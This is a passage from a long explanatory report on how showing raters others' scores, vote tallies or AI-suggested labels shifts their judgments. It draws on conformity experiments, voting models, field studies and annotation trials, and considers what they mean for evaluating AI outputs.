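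Another explanation for the gymnastics result is that the judges had learned a shared standard. Suppose a judge who deducts 0.3 points for a step on landing finds out that the rest of the panel deducts 0.1. The judge might switch to 0.1 through informational influence, thinking that the colleagues are probably right. Or the judge might adopt 0.1 as the panel's convention, without thinking it any more correct, and keep using it out of habit. Either way, the scores would stay close together after the feedback stopped. So the persistence doesn't show that the judges believed their colleagues were right, though it does rule out conformity that depends on an audience.

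Comparing panels that never met would help separate the explanations. If colleagues' scores help judges find the correct deduction, the panels' scores should move closer to each other and to an expert's reference score. If each panel instead settles on its own convention, scores should converge within panels but still differ between them. Sherif's groups showed this second pattern. The light they judged never moved, so every group's norm was wrong, yet members kept their group's norm when they judged alone.

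The rope-skipping result is also weak evidence of normative influence, because judges could have taken their colleagues' scores seriously and then gradually returned to their old scoring habits over the next 15 performances. With so few panels, the difference between the two sports could also be due to chance.

If raters conform to the tally only because others are watching, hiding it should restore their independence immediately. But they may have learned a standard from the tally, in which case they will keep using that standard once it is hidden. Evaluators who want to know how raters judge without a tally should therefore ask people who have never seen one.

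### Does a smaller spread mean better scores?

Suppose a vault deserves 8.8 and five judges give it 8.7, 8.8, 9.0, 9.1 and 9.4. Their average score is 9.0, and the judges are wrong by 0.24 points on average. If feedback moves each judge halfway towards the average score, the scores become 8.85, 8.9, 9.0, 9.05 and 9.2. The gap between the highest and lowest scores halves, and the judges are now wrong by 0.20 points on average. But the average score is still 9.0, so the panel's result is no more accurate.

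Researchers who assess sports judges treat agreement and accuracy separately. *Judging the judges* describes a statistical system that compares a gymnastics judge's marks with the gymnast's true performance level, allowing for how much judging errors usually vary on each apparatus. *Consistency of Judging Under the World Boxing 10-Point Must Scoring System* reports that combining five judges' scores gave fairly high reliability at the 2025 World Championships, but warns that reliability measures cannot detect a bias that all the judges share. For example, raters of AI outputs who all give extra credit for length can agree closely and still overrate long answers.

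Sometimes, though, a smaller spread is an improvement. When every judge on a sports panel scores every athlete, a strict judge lowers all the averages equally and doesn't change the ranking. But in AI evaluations, raters often score different items, so an output can lose points just because it went to a strict rater. If seeing colleagues' scores on finished items only made strict raters more lenient and lenient raters stricter, the combined scores would be more accurate.

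But raters could also learn their colleagues' tastes from the same display. An evaluator can get some idea of which has happened by comparing raters' rankings of the items. If their average scores move closer together but their rankings don't, they have probably aligned their use of the scale. If their rankings also become more alike, they may have adopted each other's opinions, and only a comparison with a trusted reference score can show whether those opinions are correct.

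Seeing colleagues' votes helps less in pairwise voting, because raters who must choose A or B cannot be strict or lenient and so have no scale to align. If the evaluator wants to know what share of people prefer A, there may also be no right answer that colleagues could help a rater find. Raters who change their votes because of the tally then make the result a worse measure of what people would have chosen by themselves.

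### Raters who never meet

People who rate AI outputs from home don't have to announce their scores to colleagues. In most direct comparisons, people conform less when they answer privately, but they still conform somewhat. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) reports that in one of Asch's experiments, conformity fell from 43% to 12.5% when students answered privately. In a later experiment by Abrams and colleagues, it fell from 58% to 33%.

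Bond and Smith, by contrast, found that conformity did not differ significantly according to whether the majority would learn a participant's answer. But only 14 of their 133 experiments kept the answer from the majority, and those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways. Experiments that directly compare public and private answers are better evidence.

Sowden and colleagues had 21 women each judge shades of grey on a scale from 1 to 99, both aloud and by typing privately. Three planted participants sometimes gave answers about 15 points too high or too low. The women moved about 4.3 points towards these wrong answers when they spoke and about 1.5 points when they typed, which means they gave the others' answers a weight of about 0.29 in public and 0.10 in private. With those weights, a rater whose colleagues' scores were two points away from their own on a five-point scale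 would move by about 0.6 points in public and 0.2 in private.

Those figures come from a small sample and an easy task. When the women couldn't hear each other, their answers were off by only 1.4 points on average, so they had little need of help. Choosing the better of two legal memos is much harder, and a rater may reasonably give other people's opinions more weight. The private effect could therefore be larger for difficult AI outputs than for shades of grey.

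Physical distance seems to weaken conformity too. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) describes a study in which 205 students rated cartoons and conformed more face to face than online. Sowden and colleagues also state that people conform less to a group that did the task earlier and is no longer there, but the only meta-analysis they cite for this, by Bond and Smith, left out studies of such groups.

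People can conform even when they are not in the same place. Capuano and Chekroun also describe an online music study in which 5,730 participants conformed to the ratings of earlier participants. A remote rater who sees an item's tally is in much the same position.

Remote raters may also care what their employer thinks, even if their colleagues never see their answers. If a company removes raters for disagreeing with the majority, raters have a reason to follow a tally even in private. But supervision may also have the opposite effect. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students who signed their first answers and knew that the experimenter would collect them followed the group in only about 6% of the misleading rounds. Supervisors may therefore encourage independence if they check the blind ratings, rather than only whether raters agree.

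## How does an early lead grow when each voter sees the count?

Suppose that the eleventh rater, who sees A leading an equally good system by 8 to 2, gives the count a weight of 0.3 and their own view a weight of 0.7. The chance of a vote for A is then

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59.

A misleading early lead is more likely to last if raters disregard their own evidence once the lead is large enough than if they only give the count some weight.

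### Raters who lean towards the count

In the tally-weight model, each rater votes for A with probability

(1 − *w*)*p* + *wS*.

Here *p* is the chance that a rater judging blind would choose A, *S* is A's displayed share of the votes, and *w* is the weight on the tally. *Phase transition and information cascade in a voting model* (Hisakado and Mori, 2009) analyses the same process, but treats *w* as the share of voters who are "copycats". Copycats pick each candidate with a probability equal to its share of the votes so far, and everyone else votes independently. So *w* = 0.3 can mean either that every rater gives the tally 30% of the weight or that three raters in ten are copycats.

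The expected gap between the displayed share and *p* shrinks with every vote. If *n* people have voted, the next vote is expected to lie only *w* times as far from *p* as the current share does, so averaging it in multiplies the gap by

(*n* + *w*) / (*n* + 1).

Suppose two systems are equally good, but A leads 8 to 2 after ten votes. A's share is then 80%, which is 30 percentage points above an even split. With *w* = 0.3, A's expected share falls to about 56% after 100 votes and 51.2% after 1,000. If no voter looks at the count, the expected shares are 53% and 50.3%.

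The lead in votes, however, grows. A starts six votes ahead, and its expected lead is about 12 after 100 votes and about 24 after 1,000. If the count did not influence voters, the expected lead would stay at six.

### How many independent raters is the panel worth?

Luck favours B as often as A, so over many evaluations of two equal systems these early leads cancel out. But an evaluator usually runs only one, and its result becomes less predictable. For *w* below one half and a large number of votes, the variance of A's final share is about

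*p*(1 − *p*) / ((1 − 2*w*)*n*).

For independent votes, the variance of the vote share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so *n* raters who see the count are equivalent to (1 − 2*w*)*n* independent raters. With *w* = 0.3, a hundred raters who see the count are equivalent to about forty independent ones.

To derive the factor 1 − 2*w*, let *D* be the number of votes A has beyond the expected *np*. Because of the display, the next vote adds *wD*/*n* to *D* on average, with random variation around that amount. The average of *D*² therefore grows by about 2*w*/*n* times its current value, plus *p*(1 − *p*) from the random variation. If that average equals *cn* for some constant *c*, then *c* = 2*wc* + *p*(1 − *p*), which gives *c* = *p*(1 − *p*)/(1 − 2*w*). Dividing *cn* by *n*² gives the variance of the share. *Elephants explore in spirals sometimes* (2025) proves a result of the same form for the "elephant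 random walk", in which a walker with a perfect memory bases each step on an earlier one.

For short runs, the formula predicts slightly worse outcomes than actually occur. The table gives exact results for two equal systems when raters see the count from the second vote onwards, except in the last column, which starts with a count of 8 to 2.

| Weight on the tally (*w*) | Independent raters that 100 votes are worth | Independent raters that 1,000 votes are worth | A's expected share after 100 votes, from an 8 to 2 start |
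|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 80 | 800 | 54% |
| 0.3 | 45 | 420 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 130 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 69% |

An analyst who treats 100 such votes as independent would report a margin of error of about ±10 points, but with *w* = 0.3 the real margin is about ±15.

When *w* is below 0.5, ten times as many votes give roughly ten times as much precision. Precision has no ceiling here, unlike in the earlier formula for equally correlated raters, because each vote's influence fades as the count grows. When *w* is 0.5 or higher, extra votes add much less precision. With *w* = 0.8, another 900 votes raise the effective number only from 4 to 9. Even then, the share eventually reaches *p*. According to Hisakado and Mori, it fails to do so only if every voter is a copycat, in which case early luck permanently decides the result.

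If an evaluator hides the names of equally good systems, a rater who still matches outputs to systems correctly with probability *q* gives a system tally an effective weight of *w*(2*q* − 1) instead of *w*. For a rater who is right 70% of the time and would give the tally a weight of 0.3 with the names shown, the effective weight is 0.12. At that weight, 100 raters are equivalent to about 76 independent raters, compared with 40 when the names are shown.

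### Raters who reason their way into copying

Banerjee (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) published a theory of information cascades. It assumes that one option is better, that each person has some private evidence about which, and that everyone reasons correctly from the choices made so far. Van de Rijt explains in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019) that such people should at some point ignore their own evidence and copy their predecessors, who may all be wrong.

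Suppose A is the better system and each rater's private impression is right 70% of the time. The first rater votes for whichever system seems better, so the second can work out the first rater's impression from the count. If their impressions agree, the second rater votes the same way, and if they disagree, the evidence cancels out and the second rater tosses a coin.

Suppose the first two raters have both voted for B, and the third rater's impression favours A. The first vote certainly reflects an impression in favour of B and the second probably does, so together they outweigh the third rater's own impression, and the third rater votes for B. The third rater would have voted for B with either impression, so this vote gives the fourth rater no new information, and the fourth rater faces the same decision. If the first two votes had split, the third rater would have been in the same position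 as the first.

The first two votes start a correct cascade with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.595 and a wrong one with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195. The remaining 21% of the time, the process starts again. About a quarter of cascades (0.195 out of 0.79) are therefore wrong. A cascade has begun by the fourth vote 96% of the time. If undecided raters always went with their own impression instead of tossing a coin, 16% of cascades would be wrong.

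In this example, showing the count makes each rater slightly more accurate but makes the majority vote much less accurate. A rater in a cascade is right about 75% of the time, compared with 70% alone. But if 100 raters voted without seeing the count, the majority would pick the worse system less than once in 10,000 evaluations. Even the majority of three blind raters would be right 78% of the time.

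In this model, an 8 to 2 count can also be weak evidence. It arises only when two split pairs are followed by two votes for A, which start a cascade, and then by four copied votes. It contains no more evidence than a 2 to 0 count, so the probability that A is the better system is about 75%. If the ten raters had voted blind, the same count would put that probability above 99%, but someone who sees only the count can't tell whether they did.

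### Why one model locks in and the other corrects itself

According to Van de Rijt, a worse option can keep its lead only if the next person chooses it with a probability at least as high as its current share. If it has 80% of the votes but new voters choose it only 60% of the time, its share will fall, and later voters will see a weaker lead. In the tally-weight model, the chance of a vote for A always lies between its displayed share and *p*, so an undeserved lead always shrinks. In a cascade, every new voter chooses the leading option, so the lead lasts.

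The effect of an early lead depends on whether people respond to the size of a majority or merely to its existence. Hisakado and Mori (2011), in *Digital herders and phase transition in a voting model*, replaced their proportional copycats with herders who always join the majority of the last few votes. When there were enough herders and each could see at least three votes, the election could end with most voters right or most voters wrong. Their later model, in *Two kinds of Phase transitions in a Voting model* (2012), combines this lock-in with the slow convergence of the tally-weight model.

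In laboratory tests of cascades, groups mostly recover from early errors. Goeree and colleagues had groups of 20 or 40 people guess which of two urns a computer was drawing coloured balls from. Each person saw one ball privately and all the earlier guesses, and earned money for a correct guess. According to van de Rijt's reanalysis, 77% of people guessed wrong when around 90% of earlier guesses were wrong, and 57% guessed wrong when 64% were. People relied on their own ball more than the theory predicts, which kept wrong cascades from lasting.

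Still, a straight line through those two results has a slope of about 0.77. That is a crude estimate from two points, but if *w* is anywhere near that high, the correction is very slow. People have more reason to copy in the urn task, where their only evidence is one ball, than when rating AI outputs, where they have much more evidence because they can read two full answers.

### A planted lead of 93%

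Van de Rijt also ran an experiment long enough for a false lead to disappear. He recruited 5,068 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked each person seven questions with two options, such as which wallpaper or piece of music they preferred. Among people who saw no counts, the less popular option got 31% to 41% of the choices. Another group saw running counts that began with 100 to 138 invented votes for the less popular option and 7 to 9 for the more popular one.

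The first 100 people who saw the planted lead chose the less popular option about half the time. Later participants saw a smaller lead and chose it less often, and in all seven questions a majority eventually preferred the option that had won without counts. This pattern fits the tally-weight model, so the results can be used to estimate *w*, the weight on the tally, roughly. The displayed share must have averaged about 82% over those first 100 people, while the option's share without counts averaged 37%. For about 50% to choose it, *w* must have been about 0.3.

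Correction at that pace is too slow to help much in a small evaluation. With *w* = 0.3, the planted option would stay ahead on the screen for roughly 900 real votes.

Few evaluators would plant votes, so a more relevant group is a smaller one in the same experiment, 534 people who saw honest counts that started from zero. Averaged over the seven questions, the less popular option got 36.9% of their choices, the same as among the 529 people who saw no counts. On individual questions, though, the two groups typically differed by about 4.2 points. Independent choices would produce a difference of about 3.0 points by chance, and the tally-weight model with *w* = 0.3 implies about 3.8. The model predicts this pattern of an unchanged average with more scatter, but seven questions are too few to confirm it.

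Voters probably give the tally less weight when they can easily tell the options apart. Van de Rijt describes a wine tasting by Willer and colleagues in which participants saw invented ratings from four earlier tasters. Two glasses held the same wine, and 66% of participants preferred the one with the higher ratings, counting ties as half. That implies a weight of 0.32. A third glass held that wine with vinegar added. The invented ratings put it above one of the untainted glasses, but only 17% of participants agreed. A weight of 0.32 would have produced at least 28%, so participants gave the ratings less weight when they could taste the difference.

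### The same songs in eight separate worlds

An evaluator normally sees only one outcome and can't know how differently the voting might have gone. The Music Lab experiment addressed this by running the same market several times. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers split the rest among eight "worlds", each of which started with every song at zero downloads. These participants also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

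The researchers ran two versions of the experiment. One showed the songs in a grid in random order. The other listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity more noticeable.

In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who saw no counts. A song's market share also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the group without counts. Both effects were larger when songs were listed by popularity. Quality, measured by a song's success without counts, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others.

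The results vary more but still depend on quality, which looks more like the tally-weight model than a cascade. Van de Rijt's reanalysis supports that reading. He compared each world's ranking with the ranking by people who saw no counts, separately for the earlier and later halves of the downloads. With the random grid, the average correlation rose from 0.63 in the earlier half to 0.78 in the later half, about as high as sampling noise would allow. With the sorted column, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, below the 0.75 that independent choices would have given, and it fell in one of the eight worlds.

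In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) ran a harsher test with 12,207 participants. Partway through, they inverted the popularity ranking, so that the favourite song appeared to be the least popular. This helped the weaker songs at first, but among the later participants in both inverted worlds, the favourite was already getting more downloads than the song it had swapped places with, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

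Music Lab participants also chose which songs to play, so a high count could bring a song more listeners without changing anyone's taste. This effect should be weaker for raters who see both outputs. Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, tried to separate attention from preference by asking people on Mechanical Turk to recommend science stories from a list of 100. Displayed vote counts affected a story's popularity about half as much as its content or its position in the list.

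People recommended 50% of the stories they opened when they couldn't see counts and 66% when they could. The counts may have changed their opinions, but people also opened fewer stories when they could see counts, and may have opened mainly the ones they already expected to like. Either way, the drop in reading is worrying for an evaluator, because a rater who sees a tally and considers the question settled may not open a long deliverable.

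### One extra up-vote

In the best-known field experiment, reported in *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor worked with a news site that MIT News compares to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. Over five months they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to start with one extra up-vote, one extra down-vote or neither.

*Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) reports that an extra up-vote on a comment made further up-votes 32% more likely and raised the final score by 25% on average. After an extra down-vote, users tended to correct the score by voting the comment up. The paper calls the general result path dependence, meaning that early ratings change later ones.

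The tally-weight model can explain why the lead from an early up-vote grew. A comment's score is its up-votes minus its down-votes, and in the model a lead measured in votes keeps growing even as the percentage of up-votes returns to normal. But the model has the same rule for up-votes and down-votes, so it can't explain why the effect grew only for up-votes. Muchnik and colleagues point to users' general tendency to vote up and to higher turnout on the comments they had altered. Turnout should matter less with paid raters, who have to judge every item they receive. In a pairwise comparison, a vote for one output is also a vote against the other, so there is no obvious way for the same asymmetry to arise.

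Later field experiments also found that early support attracts more support, but they found less evidence that the lead keeps building on itself. Van de Rijt recounts that in 2014 he and colleagues gave four positive ratings to some new product reviews on the site Epinions. Those reviews then received 1.19 times as many further positive ratings as reviews given none, but slightly fewer than reviews given one. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, projects with four planted donations attracted about eight times as many further donations as projects with none, but were no more likely to reach their funding goal.

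### When the screen only says who is ahead

Some displays name the leader without giving a count. In *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020) asked Mechanical Turk workers to choose the better of two answers to questions such as how many dots a picture contained. Workers chose the top answer 52% of the time when it had no label and 59% of the time when the screen described it as the more popular one, although the researchers had picked it at random.

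A label marking the leading output has the same effect whether the lead is one vote or a hundred. Suppose that 45% of raters judging blind would choose A, and that the label and the top position together add nine points for whichever output is ahead. If A gets ahead by luck, 54% of raters then choose it and it stays ahead. This is the lock-in of the cascade model, and it can happen even if no rater entirely ignores their own judgement. If only 35% would choose A blind, its share rises to just 44% and the lead disappears. Burghardt and colleagues reached the same conclusion in simulations, where ranking by popularity reliably found the better answer only when the difference in quality was large enough. A "currently leading" badge could therefore distort a close comparison for longer than showing the actual figure of 51%.

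### Voters who already know the result

Elections provide evidence from people with real preferences and no experimenter watching. Political scientists call a shift towards the leader a bandwagon effect and a shift towards the trailing side an underdog effect.

Until 2005, voters in French territories west of the mainland, such as Martinique and French Polynesia, could still vote for president after television had announced the mainland result. France then moved their vote to the day before. Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, compared these territories with eastern ones that had always voted first. Between the 2002 and 2007 elections, turnout rose from 46% to 65% in the west and from 55% to 64% in the east. The researchers estimate that knowing the result had reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points, or between 6 and 18 depending on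 the method. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* reports a smaller drop, of 3 to 4 points, after Belgian and Swiss media released exit polls early in the second round.

Neither model covers people who decide not to vote. On public rating sites, volunteers may lose interest in a comparison that looks settled, and those who keep voting may not be typical.

Morton and colleagues also report a bandwagon effect, but the evidence for it is weak. Before the reform, each extra point of the leader's margin on the mainland was associated with about 1.2 extra points in the western territories. Afterwards it was associated with about 4 points fewer. The difference between the slopes is statistically significant, but the slope after the reform is estimated from only four contests: the two rounds in 2007, which Nicolas Sarkozy led by larger margins, and the two in 2012, which François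 Hollande led by smaller ones. If the territories simply preferred Hollande to Sarkozy, the slope would be steeply negative whatever their voters knew. The study also can't distinguish people who switched to the leader from supporters of the other side who stayed at home.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of Brazil's 2018 election, in which technical faults made some people vote after the first results were out. The study's findings suggested a sizeable bandwagon effect. In India, where a ban on publishing polls took effect at different times in different states, trailing parties did better when voters could see polls. In an experiment on charities, people were more likely to donate to those that most other participants supported.

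Lammers and colleagues then followed 1,007 Polish voters from a month before the 2019 parliamentary election until after it. Voters who knew less about politics were more likely to switch to a leading party, and voters who cared more about equal outcomes were more likely to switch to a trailing one. The wish to belong to a group did not explain the bandwagon effect. The researchers found both patterns again in simulated elections in the United States and the European Union, where they manipulated expertise and fairness concerns. People therefore seem to follow the leader because they lack other information to go on, which suggests that raters working outside their own field would follow a tally most.

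Both effects depend on who is ahead, so they call for a slightly different formula, in which the chance of a vote for A is

*p* + *k*(*S* − 0.5).

A positive *k* gives a bandwagon effect, and a negative *k* gives an underdog effect. Suppose 60% of raters would choose A without seeing the count. A's share of the vote then settles at about 64% with *k* = 0.3 and about 58% with *k* = −0.3. Unlike the tally-weight model, this version shifts the final win rate no matter how many people vote.

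If a rating project has equal numbers of both kinds of rater, *k* averages zero. The win rate is then 60%, the same as without the display, even though every rater has responded to the display.

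## What happens when data annotators see an answer or a count first?

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly shown some raters of AI outputs a running tally and hidden it from others. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests whether earlier scores sway language models acting as judges, not human raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people check facts after seeing an AI's searches, evidence and verdict, but not other people's verdicts. *SlopBench* (2026) asks visitors which of two texts is sloppier, with names hidden and sides randomised, but doesn't test the effect of showing the standings.

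Old voting records are a poor substitute for a trial. SlopBench's raw vote log is unpublished, and its older votes don't record exactly which outputs the visitor saw. Even with a complete log, comparing votes before and after a dashboard was introduced could mislead, because raters also change for other reasons. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) investigates a rise in votes that both AI answers are bad. After accounting for changes in prompts, models and interface, it attributes the rest of the rise to the judges.

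*The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) describes a sharper change at Microsoft's search engine Bing. A quality score based on human labels fell by close to 1.5 points almost overnight, when it usually moved by about 0.1. The drop came mainly from raters in a few countries, possibly because a religious festival had started, and new labels brought the score back to normal. If an evaluator had started showing raters a tally that day, they would probably have mistaken the drop for an effect of the tally.

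The nearest randomised experiments showed annotators either a suggested label or a count of earlier workers' votes.

### Annotators who saw a language model's labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 annotators made over 7,000 annotations. In the main part, annotators labelled 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about Covid and vaccination, and could apply any of 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a label normally counted if at least three of them chose it.

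Some annotators worked without help. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as answers already highlighted on the form. The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also chose.

| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

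When annotators saw no suggestions, 60% of GPT-4's labels did not get a majority. Roughly 70% to 80% of these labels got one when annotators saw them as suggestions, assuming the suggestions didn't put anyone off a label they would have chosen anyway. The ranges cover all three formats, so telling people that the suggestions came from AI made a difference of a few percentage points at most. Suggestions from a second model, Llama 3.1, had a smaller effect, with 65% of its labels getting a majority.

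GPT-4's suggestions did not save time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on each quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although those who saw suggestions also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but did not do significantly better on questions that tested their understanding.

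The suggestions also changed which motives appeared common among New Yorkers. Without help, annotators found only four quotes in which people based vaccine decisions on data, but they found 19 when shown GPT-4's suggestions as plain text. At the higher count, this motive tied for second most common among the personal motives.

### Testing a model on labels it influenced

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the annotators' majority labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the correct labels and adds fewer wrong ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels that its own suggestions had influenced. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The scores rose because the annotators' labels had moved closer to the models' output, not because the models had improved.

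A simpler case, with one label per item, shows how this happens. Suppose a model's labels match those of unassisted annotators on a share *m* of items. If annotators see the model's label and copy it on a share *a* of items, regardless of what it is, the measured match becomes

*a* + (1 − *a*)*m*.

If *m* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, a model that matches people 60% of the time appears to match them 80% of the time.

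This can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a second model is better, matching unassisted annotators 70% of the time, but agrees with the first model on only 60% of items. Because half of the answer key consists of the first model's labels, the second model scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%, while the first model, which is worse, scores 80%.

Labels influenced by GPT-4's suggestions would probably also inflate the scores of models that resemble it, such as Llama, though by less than they inflate GPT-4's own. Llama scored 0.62 when the researchers used GPT-4's labels as the answer key and 0.44 against labels from unassisted people.

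Some of the increase may be a real improvement in the labels. With 20 labels to consider for every quote, annotators probably overlooked some that applied, and a suggestion could have reminded them. Unassisted annotators also agreed with each other only to a low or moderate degree, so their majority vote was an imperfect standard of correctness. The experiment had no trusted expert labels to distinguish useful reminders from copying. An evaluator who sees only the 0.79 can't distinguish them either, and so can't treat it as evidence that the model is good.

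Showing voters a tally of votes for each system creates a similar circularity. Suppose a leaderboard puts system A ahead after 400 votes, and the evaluator checks this result against the next 400. If the new voters have seen the leaderboard, some of their agreement with it comes from having seen it, and the early result will look more reliable than it was.

### When annotators can check the answer

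Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people a more objective task. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, along with a greenhouse gas emissions figure "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves so they could control which ones were wrong.

The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how people handled the remaining seven, and neither group became noticeably more suspicious or trusting. If raters treat tallies in the same way, a tally that misleads them on the first few items may still influence them on later ones.

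People's attitudes to AI mattered more. Those who viewed AI and automation favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. Only 1,230 participants had completed the attitude survey, a week before the task. The study also couldn't randomly assign attitudes, so some other difference between these people could explain the result. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect.

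The researchers also made half the participants type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer of the correct suggestions but accepted more of the wrong ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. Rating software that asks for a written reason only when a rater disagrees with the majority could discourage disagreement in the same way.

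These results are compatible with the strong effect that Schroeder and colleagues found, because the two experiments tested different things. Schroeder and colleagues compared people who saw suggestions with people who saw none, whereas everyone in the emissions experiment saw suggestions. The emissions experiment can therefore show that early errors didn't change people's trust, but not how much the suggestions influenced them overall.

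The type of task probably explains part of the difference too. People can check an emissions figure against the table, but they have no similar reference for deciding whether a remark about vaccines expresses mistrust. In the emissions task, participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Some participants might have made the same mistake without a suggestion, but the pattern fits the idea that people rely more on a displayed answer when they can't easily check it.

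Raters of AI outputs judge both questions with checkable answers and questions of taste. A displayed tally should influence them less when they check whether a spreadsheet adds up than when they choose the better of two poems.

An earlier experiment also found that trust stayed stable. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), 21 students labelled the opinions in tweets. One group saw suggestions from a fixed model and accepted 73% of them in the first round and 72% in the second. On a set of test tweets, this group was right 91% of the time, compared with 71% for students who had no suggestions.

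That gain is probably overstated. The test tweets came from the 200 expert-labelled tweets the researchers had used to train the model, and 97% of its suggestions for them were correct. On tweets held back from training, only 68% of its suggestions were correct. A student who was right 71% of the time would gain a lot by copying suggestions that were 97% correct, but would lose slightly by copying suggestions that were 68% correct.

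### How a suggested label differs from a tally

Ten people who judged independently usually provide better evidence than one model, so a rater has more reason to follow a tally of their answers than a single suggested label. Unlike a suggested label, a tally can also show dissent, which greatly reduced conformity in Asch's experiments.

In the vaccine experiment, suggestions also drew attention to labels that annotators might have forgotten. A tally can't help in this way in a pairwise comparison, because both options are already on the screen. This is a reason to expect tallies to have a smaller effect than the jump from 40% to over 80%.

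When annotators see a running count, each vote they cast changes the count that later annotators see. Even if a count affects each person less than a model's suggestion does, its influence can build up over many votes. An error in a model's suggestion also reaches everyone who sees it, but it doesn't grow, because annotators' answers don't change the suggestion.

It is less clear whether people follow machines more readily than they follow other people. Telling the annotators in New York that AI was the source made little difference, but those who weren't told may have guessed. Beck and colleagues cite research by Glickman and Sharot suggesting that interacting with AI can amplify people's biases more than interacting with other people does. But a rater who distrusts AI might ignore a model's label and still follow ten colleagues.

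The suggestion experiments therefore indicate that raters are likely to adopt displayed answers to subjective questions, but they can't be used to estimate *w*, the weight a rater gives a tally. Experiments that displayed votes are more useful for that.

### Crowd workers who saw earlier votes

*Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Eickhoff, 2018) comes closest to testing the effect of showing raters a tally for each item. Workers on Mechanical Turk read a document and judged whether it was relevant to a search topic. Expert assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, supplied the answer key, and workers who saw no tally matched it about 80% of the time.

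Eickhoff first gave workers a made-up count, from 0 to 10, of how many of ten previous users had judged the document relevant. The higher the count, the more often workers called the document relevant, whether it was or not. Counts between 4 and 6 had little effect, and high counts raised the share of "relevant" judgments somewhat more than low counts lowered it.

He then showed other workers the true votes so far, and accuracy fell from 80% to 76%. In a larger experiment with 4,500 topic-document pairs and three workers per pair, accuracy was 69% when workers saw the true votes and 79% when they didn't. The drop ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across nine sets of topics and was statistically significant in six.

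Eickhoff attributes the loss of accuracy to early wrong votes that later workers followed. That explanation seems incomplete, because workers who follow earlier votes also copy the right ones, and most votes were right. In the tally-weight model, the average rater is as accurate with the count as without it, and in a cascade the average rater is slightly more accurate. Something else must have lowered accuracy. Workers who saw votes may have read the documents less carefully, much as people in Hogg and Lerman's experiment opened fewer stories when they could see counts. If so, showing a tally can make individual raters less accurate as well as the combined result.

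The errors affected the evaluation of search systems. Eickhoff used each set of labels to rank systems that had entered past competitions, then compared the rankings with those based on NIST's labels. The rank correlation, averaged over eight competitions, was about 0.86 for labels from workers who saw no votes and 0.74 for labels from workers who saw them. Systems trained on the labels of workers who saw votes also performed worse in all six comparisons. Hogg and Lerman found less harm to the combined result. Showing vote counts made popularity more unequal across stories but did not significantly weaken the match between the stories' popularity and their underlying appeal.

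Eickhoff also tested what happens when people commit to an answer too early. Workers first judged a document from its age, its length and a meaningless random number, then saw the text and could change their answer. Their final accuracy was 67%, compared with 81% for workers who saw everything at once. A gap this size would be expected if about 44% of the workers had kept their first answer. By contrast, the peer review trial by Liu and colleagues found no significant anchoring on first scores. Eickhoff's Mechanical Turk workers earned three cents per label, so they had little reason to reconsider. A blind rating should also be a much better starting point than these guesses, because the rater has already read the output.

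Thomas and colleagues describe Eickhoff's effects as extreme cases because he manipulated the interface to produce them. This objection is fair for the invented counts but weaker for the experiments with true votes, which a company could easily reproduce by accident. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* reviewed crowdsourcing research from 2018 to 2020 and concluded that researchers typically did not consider such biases as a source of bad data.

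### Being ahead or being far ahead

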